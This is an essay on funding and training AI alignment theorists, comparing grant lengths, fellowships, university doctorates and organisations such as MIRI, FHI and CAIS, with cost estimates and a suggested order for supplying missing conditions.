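The length of a grant affects which problems it rewards. Suppose a funder renews a grant only if the researcher has produced a visible result. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that a foundational problem has a 15% chance of producing one in any given year, an easier problem has an 80% chance, and these chances stay the same throughout.

| Length of grant | Foundational problem: chance of renewal | Easier problem: chance of renewal | Ratio |
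|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8% | 55% | 7.1 |
| 1 year | 15% | 80% | 5.3 |
| 3 years | 39% | 99% | 2.6 |
| 5 years | 56% | over 99% | 1.8 |

People working on easier problems are more than five times as likely to survive as those working on harder ones under yearly reviews, but less than twice as likely under five-year grants.

That alone doesn't make long grants a better use of money. Fifteen one-year grants and three five-year grants both pay for 15 years of work, and at 15% a year either set would produce an average of 2.25 results from foundational problems. Long grants are better if a researcher's chances improve as she learns the problem, or if short grants discourage people from attempting it. Both seem likely in theoretical work, where a newcomer may spend the first year learning why the obvious approaches fail. But if a researcher is unsuited to the problem, finding that out with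 a five-year grant costs five times as much as with a one-year grant.

One-year grants are best for trying out a problem. Their main drawback is that a researcher must apply for the next grant around month nine, when a paper she sent to a mathematics journal in month six is probably still under review. Funders could pay outside experts to read her work, including an account of what failed, and renew the grant if the experts think she now understands the problem better than other people do.

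A post of two or three years gives a researcher time to abandon one approach and try another. It is the natural next step for a fellow who has done well, and a non-profit can create one much faster than a university can. The employer may close or lose interest, as happened at MIRI. A funder can reduce this risk by attaching the money to the researcher, so that she can take her remaining salary to another organisation or a university.

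University posts last longest and depend least on what alignment funders currently like. But the department decides whom to hire and promote, so a theorist has to satisfy mathematicians, computer scientists or philosophers as well as people in alignment. Somebody who proves theorems that complexity theorists admire can do both, but a theorist who is still working out what the right concepts are will find it much harder, at least until she has tenure. University hiring is also slow and vulnerable to the current cuts, a serious objection for anyone who expects AI to transform research within two or three years.

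Even a small programme would need many permanent posts to give its theorists the same chance of a permanent job that philosophers have. If it trains ten theorists a year and wants 40% of them to find a permanent job, it needs four openings a year. If 5% of theorists leave their posts each year, that takes 4/0.05 = 80 posts. A growing field needs fewer, but only while it keeps growing. Three-year posts would need far less money, since 12 of them produce four openings a year, but each holder would then have to find another job.

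A programme that can't afford this could still fund two three-year posts a year and announce them before the fellowship begins. Six people would hold posts at a time, which would cost $900,000 a year at $150,000 each, including overheads. The announcement should explain that outside experts will read one piece of work from each applicant, which can be a careful account of a failed attempt. With ten fellows, a fellow has on average only a one in five chance of a post, but she knows from the first day that choosing the harder problem won't count against her.

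## Choosing which missing condition to supply first

Few programmes can supply every missing condition at once, so most have to decide what to pay for first. A small programme that pays for six three-year posts may have little money left, and the posts do no good if the fellows competing for them have no problems worth solving.

### Three questions to ask

1. Has apprenticeship succeeded anywhere without this condition? If so, the condition can probably wait.
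2. Does it depend on another condition that is also missing? Referees need papers to read, so there is no point in paying them before anyone has had time to write one.
3. Can money supply it within a year or two? A programme can find a referee in a month, but it can't buy agreement among experts.

The designer lists the conditions that the programme lacks and puts at the bottom any that training has succeeded without. She ranks each of the others above the conditions that depend on it. If money can supply the top condition soon, she buys it. If not, she starts the slow work of building it and spends most of this year's budget on the next condition that would be useful without it.

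To find out whether training works without something, we need cases that had some of the conditions and lacked others.

### Four groups with only some of the conditions

Scott Aaronson's group at the University of Texas at Austin trains people partly through ordinary doctorates. Aaronson announced the group's grant in *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, when two doctoral students and several undergraduates were already working with him. The students get a university's courses, an experienced supervisor, and established conferences and journals that can referee a complexity proof. The grant lasts three years, too short to fund a new student through a five-year doctorate, but a university can often cover the remaining years with paid teaching.

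The group is still short of problems. Aaronson links this to what he calls his central difficulty, that nearly all recent progress in alignment has come from trying things out, so a theorist can't easily see where to start. The group can move quickly when somebody brings it a good problem. For example, Christiano supplied the no-coincidence question, and Dunbar proved a theorem about it while still an undergraduate.

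MIRI's agent foundations team had years of salary, a shared agenda and colleagues who understood it, but little outside review. Most of its work appeared on MIRI's own website or the Alignment Forum, and from late 2018 MIRI kept much of its new research private by default. The team still produced the 2016 result on unproved mathematical claims and *Embedded Agency*, so people can do strong theoretical work with little outside review. This is weaker evidence about beginners, because MIRI mostly hired people who were already good at mathematics.

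The lack of referees may have hurt the team more at the end. When MIRI changed direction in 2024, its theorists needed new employers and funders, who would have found a refereed record easier to judge. Another organisation also had to take on the work. Lucas Teixeira wrote in the comments on *Why I funded PIBBSS* that MIRI's change gave PIBBSS a reason to host theorists whose work didn't fit his own preference for quick experimental feedback.

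In 2018 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, started the Research Scholars Programme, which paid young researchers a salary for two years and let them choose what to do. The institute started it because, as Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, people who applied for its jobs often seemed too focused on narrow topics. The programme took nine of about 150 applicants, then ten of about 250.

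In *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like*, about 11 of the 19 scholars describe the result. One compared the programme with writing a master's thesis in mathematics. For the thesis, a supervisor had suggested the theorem, a proof was either valid or not, and the scholar had years of experience and a community of peers to help choose a direction. On the programme, the scholar had to choose among methods from every discipline, often with no way to tell whether a paper was good or whether the work was going fast enough. This is unusually good evidence because the same person did both, although a master's thesis is also easier than open-ended research.

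Several scholars loved the freedom, and one called the programme the best career decision they could have made at the time. The programme also gave them some structure, with six-week project cycles, quarterly reviews, a larger project in the second year and something like a supervisor for each project. Even so, one of the few philosophers wanted more senior people who could give guidance in the subject. The project manager who collected the answers left some out and warned that the sample probably wasn't representative.

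The Future of Humanity Institute's *Next steps for departing research scholars* gives the plans of eight of the first ten people to leave. Three had jobs at the institute, one had a postdoctoral fellowship in AI ethics, one was going to a policy centre, one had $200,000 to run a new research organisation, and two were starting further degrees or had offers to do so. These are good results for a programme that helps people find a direction. But only one or two of the eight were going into anything close to alignment research, so the results are little evidence of whether two free years would produce an alignment theorist.

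The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, recruited people already trained in a discipline. A dozen academic philosophers spent seven months there and wrote 21 papers, according to the center's *AISN #28* (2023). That is about three papers per fellow per year, whereas philosophers in APDA's survey had published a median of one article by the end of their doctorate. The comparison overstates the fellows' productivity, because many of their papers were still drafts and they may have started some before they arrived.

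Some of the work has lasted. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* lists a draft of Thornley's shutdown theorems from October 2023 and an article by another fellow in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*. The fellowship asked fellows to find and clarify unclear concepts in existing writing on AI safety, so they didn't have to invent a field to work in. They could publish in ordinary philosophy journals, and they also started a special issue of *Philosophical Studies*, which received over 30 papers. A contributor to the fellowship's research edited the issue with the Center's director, so the venue was not entirely independent.

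Seven months was enough partly because the fellows had done most of their training elsewhere. They were doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and professors, according to *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*.

| Case | Time | Problems | Agreement on correctness | Referees | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics doctorate | About 6 years | Yes | Yes | Yes | Few permanent posts |
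| Philosophy doctorate | 5 to 7 years | Yes | On competence, probably | Yes | Permanent posts for about 40% |
| Aaronson's group | A doctorate or a two-year post | Too few | On proofs | Yes | Mainly in computer science |
| MIRI's team | Years | Its own agenda | On proofs | Few | Until 2024 |
| Research Scholars Programme | 2 years | Scholars found their own | Little | Not built in | Temporary posts |
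| Philosophy fellowship | 7 months, after earlier training | From existing papers | As in philosophy | Yes | In philosophy |

Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and this table has only six cases. The cases also differ in whom they admitted, what they were for and how anyone measured success. We chose them knowing roughly how they had turned out. One funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), paid for Aaronson's group and the philosophy fellowship and was the Future of Humanity Institute's most important donor, so these three cases partly reflect its taste. The six cases can suggest an order for supplying the conditions, but they can't prove that the order is right.

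### The order that the cases suggest

| Condition | Has training worked without it? | What it depends on | Can money supply it within two years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | No clear case | People who can pose them | In part |
| Time | Only for people with earlier training | Problems | Yes |
| Referees | In part, at MIRI | Drafts worth reading | Yes, within weeks |
| Jobs | Yes, in both doctorates | Evidence of good work | Temporary ones |
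| Agreement on correctness | Yes, in philosophy, if we mean agreement on results | Shared examples of good work | No |

Problems are the condition to supply first because nobody in these cases clearly did well without them. Aaronson's group has nearly every other condition but is still looking for problems, and Refine, which set none, fell short of its aim. AFFINE's organisers would disagree, and the Research Scholars Programme gives their view some support, since several of its scholars found a direction by exploring freely. But those scholars had two years, while someone who explores for two months of a 12-week fellowship has only about a month left to work on what they find.

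Time is the second condition to supply. Dunbar shows that an undergraduate with a good problem and a good supervisor can prove a useful theorem. But a single theorem doesn't make someone an independent researcher, and none of the cases shows a beginner becoming one in a few months.

Referees would rank lower on MIRI's example alone, but they are cheap and quick to find, and people who run programmes have felt their absence. Before the Alignment Journal existed, Clem, who had just led PIBBSS's fellowship, wrote in a comment on *Why I funded PIBBSS* that the lack of a venue mainly for basic research was holding this kind of work back.

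Jobs are the hardest condition to rank. The doctorates suggest that training can succeed without much job security, but that evidence comes only from people who enrolled. It leaves out anyone who looked at the job market and became an engineer instead. A programme that keeps losing its best applicants to industry should therefore give jobs higher priority.

Agreement on correctness, at least in the strong sense of agreeing on results, is the last condition to supply. Funding can't produce it, and people will probably agree more as they work on the same problems and read each other's referee reports.

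A programme that already has one of these conditions should skip it. A MATS stream built around ARC's questions already has problems to work on, so it should probably supply time first. AFFINE has deliberately avoided setting problems, so its organisers would have to decide whether they agree with the top row of the table.

### Who will do the supervising?

The usual list of conditions assumes an experienced supervisor. A doctoral student in mathematics has a supervisor who completed the same training, has abandoned a problem too late at least once, and knows roughly what work looks like a month before it produces a result. The supervisor also helps supply the other conditions by suggesting the problem, finding the gap in the proof, guessing which journal will take the paper, and recommending the student for a job.

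Alignment theory has few mentors who have finished the kind of work a fellow is attempting. Many of the field's central problems remain unsolved, so even an experienced mentor may never have done so. Refine and AFFINE tried to manage without a mentor for each participant.

A supervisor also has to know the student's subject. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led the Research Scholars Programme, has an Oxford doctorate in mathematics, according to the University of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. But his scholars' topics ranged from molecular manufacturing to the ethics statements that conferences require authors to write, and no single mathematician could supervise all of that closely. Bringing in other senior supervisors was also hard. Sandberg says that senior appointments from outside philosophy were nearly impossible because the institute belonged to Oxford's philosophy faculty.

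Producing supervisors from scratch takes a long time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten supervisors each take three doctoral students for five years, and that six of the 30 graduates go on to supervise alignment theory. The field then has 16 supervisors if nobody leaves. If each of the ten instead takes three new fellows every year, they train 150 people in those five years, and only 4% of them need to become supervisors to produce the same six. So a one-year programme can produce as many supervisors as the doctorate even if its graduates are only a fifth as likely to supervise later. Nobody knows how the real rates compare, but MATS could count how many of its theory alumni now mentor others, and how many of those also have a doctorate.

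New fields have always faced this shortage, and some of their founders found supervisors in neighbouring subjects. Turing did not yet have a doctorate when he worked out his definition of computation. He had learned about the question from lectures by Max Newman, a topologist. Newman had no theory of computation to teach, but he could recognise a good argument, and he read Turing's draft and helped him publish it.

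Two people can also share the job of mentoring. Dunbar benefited from Aaronson, who knew how to prove things about complexity, and from Christiano, who knew why the no-coincidence question mattered for AI, though only one of them was his supervisor. A programme could arrange this deliberately by pairing each fellow with both an experienced mathematician or philosopher and someone from alignment who is responsible for the choice of question.

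It can also recruit people who finished their training elsewhere and retrain them. Ryan Kidd thought PIBBSS had a decent record of recruiting experienced academics from outside computer science and helping them apply their skills to AI safety. His examples include Adam Shai, who uses computational mechanics, a branch of physics, to study how AI models represent the world. Nora Ammann cautioned that Shai's ideas were already fairly mature when PIBBSS began to support them. That maturity also makes experienced people attractive recruits, because someone who has already developed a research agenda can supervise a student much sooner than a recent graduate can.

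If we add supervisors to the ranking, they go above problems, because experienced people supply most of a field's good problems. A funder can't train a new supervisor within two years, but can pay for a day a week of an existing one's time.

### What $1 million buys

During an extension, MATS pays fellows $7,680 a month, or $92,160 a year. Before overheads, $1 million would therefore pay for nearly 11 years of fellows' time, enough for two five-year places. MATS also allows each fellow $8,000 a month for computing. A fellow who spent the whole allowance would cost $188,160 a year, so $1 million would cover only 5.3 years. A theorist who works on a whiteboard needs almost none of the computing allowance, but one who has AI systems attempt hundreds of proofs could use a lot of it.

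An older grant suggests a similar cost for a year of a researcher's time. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme* records a total of $1,586,224 awarded in May 2020. The Future of Humanity Institute's recruiting notice advertised around eight two-year places for the following spring. If the grant covered those eight places and nothing else, each scholar cost about $99,000 a year.

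Reviewing is much cheaper. At $3,000 a paper, $1 million would pay for reviews of about 330 papers, whereas the first ILIAD volume had only nine. A programme can therefore pay for all the refereeing it needs and keep most of its money. If it spends $921,600 of the $1 million on ten one-year places, it can still have 26 papers reviewed, more than two for each fellow.

The harder choice is between more fellows and people to supervise or employ them. The table uses an invented cost of $200,000 a year for an experienced theorist and, as in the previous section, $150,000 a year for a three-year post.

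| First missing condition | Main purchase | One-year places for fellows | Papers reviewed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Places for fellows | 10 | 26 | $999,600 |
| Supervisors or problems | Two experienced theorists for a year | 6 | 15 | $997,960 |
| Jobs | One three-year post | 5 | 29 | $997,800 |

If referees are all that is missing, reviewing 20 papers costs $60,000 and leaves $940,000 for other uses. The table has no row for agreement on correctness because there is hardly anything to buy that would produce it. A programme can at least measure that agreement with the two-marker test described earlier. Having two outsiders each mark 20 short notes, at $460 a report, would cost $18,400.

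Hiring the two theorists would cut the number of places from ten to six. This is worthwhile if close supervision raises a fellow's chance of finishing something good by more than two-thirds, because six fellows would then achieve more than ten. For example, if a fifth of poorly supervised fellows succeed and two-fifths of well supervised ones do, the programme gets 2.4 successes on average instead of 2. The theorists would also leave written problems for the next group of fellows. But if the programme already has good mentors with time to spare, the extra supervision will add much less, and the programme should keep the ten places.

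How a programme divides the years also matters. Ten fellow-years could support two people for five years each or ten people for one. They could also support five people for a year and then the best two for another two and a half. The Future of Humanity Institute used a slower version of this last approach for its staff. It hired people for two or three years and offered an extension to perhaps 30% of them, because it wanted to take chances on people but had no practical way to dismiss them later. Sandberg thinks the short contracts also selected for people who loved the work more than the career.

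A one-year trial is harsher, so the programme should choose the two by how well they understand their problem, as suggested earlier for renewing grants.

A donor who wants good philosophical papers soon should probably hire trained philosophers for a few months, as the philosophy fellowship did. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety $1,433,000 for the fellowship, a workshop and some competition prizes. Even if the fellowship took the whole grant, that comes to about $68,000 for each of its 21 papers. Short-term hiring creates few new researchers, but it may show experienced ones that alignment is worth their time, and they could supervise students later.

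### Inside or outside a university

A donor can place students in existing doctoral programmes or build the conditions somewhere else. Universities already have supervisors, referees who know the discipline and several years of funding for many students, so a donor who places students there has less to build. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley is evidence that doctoral programmes can work for AI safety. According to CHAI's *Progress Report*, its students published 32 papers in the year to April 2023, and four students completed doctorates. Those four had jobs lined up at DeepMind, Carnegie Mellon, another Berkeley research group and a new company working on AI safety. Much of the centre's work involves machine-learning experiments, so this is weaker evidence about theorists.

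Universities take a long time to bring in new doctoral students. Applicants to Aaronson's department apply in December and arrive the following August or September, so a donor who decides in January to fund a new student waits about 20 months. Funding students who are already enrolled avoids this delay. The Future of Humanity Institute did this from 2018 with scholarships for Oxford doctoral students in subjects from law to zoology. Funding enrolled students could also help some good people affected by cuts elsewhere, since Aaronson wrote when he announced his grant that the National Science Foundation had reportedly halved its new graduate fellowships.

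The institute also shows how a university can fail as a host. Much of its largest grant, £13.3 million, went unspent because the philosophy faculty could handle little hiring and then froze it from 2020. The faculty also froze the institute's fundraising from that year. In late 2023 it announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed in April 2024. Sandberg, who gives one side of the story, blames slow and rigid administration but also admits that the institute put too little effort into its relationship with the faculty.

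The institute's AI governance team had already left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and, in Sandberg's account, did very well as an independent organisation. Independence protected it from the faculty's decisions, but any independent organisation still depends on its donors and leaders. MIRI, for example, had no faculty to freeze its hiring, but its theorists still lost their place when it changed direction.

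These cases suggest that a donor should fund students in ordinary departments rather than build a special institute inside one. A doctoral student in mathematics can usually finish even if the research centre that funded her closes. She still needs someone who works on alignment to advise her, because her department may have nobody who can judge whether her question matters.

Outside programmes suit people who already have a doctorate, since they can start on a good problem without another five years of training. They also suit a donor who expects AI to overtake human researchers soon. Under the invented figures used earlier, a new doctorate is worthwhile only if human research stays useful for at least six to seven and a half years. If AI takes longer to overtake researchers, a doctorate with a second adviser from alignment is probably the better choice for beginners, as long as the money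 reaches the student.

A donor can check that within months. The institute's administrators had to read and write 308 emails to get access to one small grant after both the funder and the university had approved it, and they jokingly named that amount of work "the Oxford". If nobody has paid the first student or postdoctoral researcher after six months, the donor should ask why before sending more money.

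The next check comes at the end of the second year, when many students choose a research adviser. The donor can show each proposed thesis question to two alignment researchers at other institutions and ask whether they would use the answer. If neither researcher would use the answer to most students' questions, the donor is paying to train ordinary mathematicians and philosophers, perhaps very good ones, whom their departments could have trained without the donor.

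An outside programme fails differently, because its fellows may start quickly and get along well while nobody else reads their work. If the programme offers to pay outside experts for reports and most refuse, either the papers are hard to follow or few people care about the question. The Alignment Journal was short of reviewers when it opened, so even a promising venue can have trouble finding them early on, but it is a bad sign if the shortage continues a year later.

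It is also a warning sign if a programme's first two cohorts find theoretical work only with the programme itself, because those jobs will disappear if its donor leaves. Three of the eight research scholars who announced their plans had jobs at the institute that trained them, but this is no cause for alarm because the other five were going to five different places. The designer should also add up how much of the funding for fellows, mentors and later posts comes from one source. If it is more than half, that donor could remove several conditions at once by changing its mind.

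Fellows can help a programme find out which condition is missing. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on its 2023 fellowship describes reports that fellows wrote at the start, middle and end, including a pre-mortem, in which they imagined that their project had failed and explained why. The organisers believed that the reports and a closing symposium led to more and better work that outsiders could assess. A programme could keep each pre-mortem and compare it with what went wrong. If six fellows out of ten had nobody to ask when a proof broke down, the programme should spend next year's money on supervisors, even if another condition ranks first in the table above.
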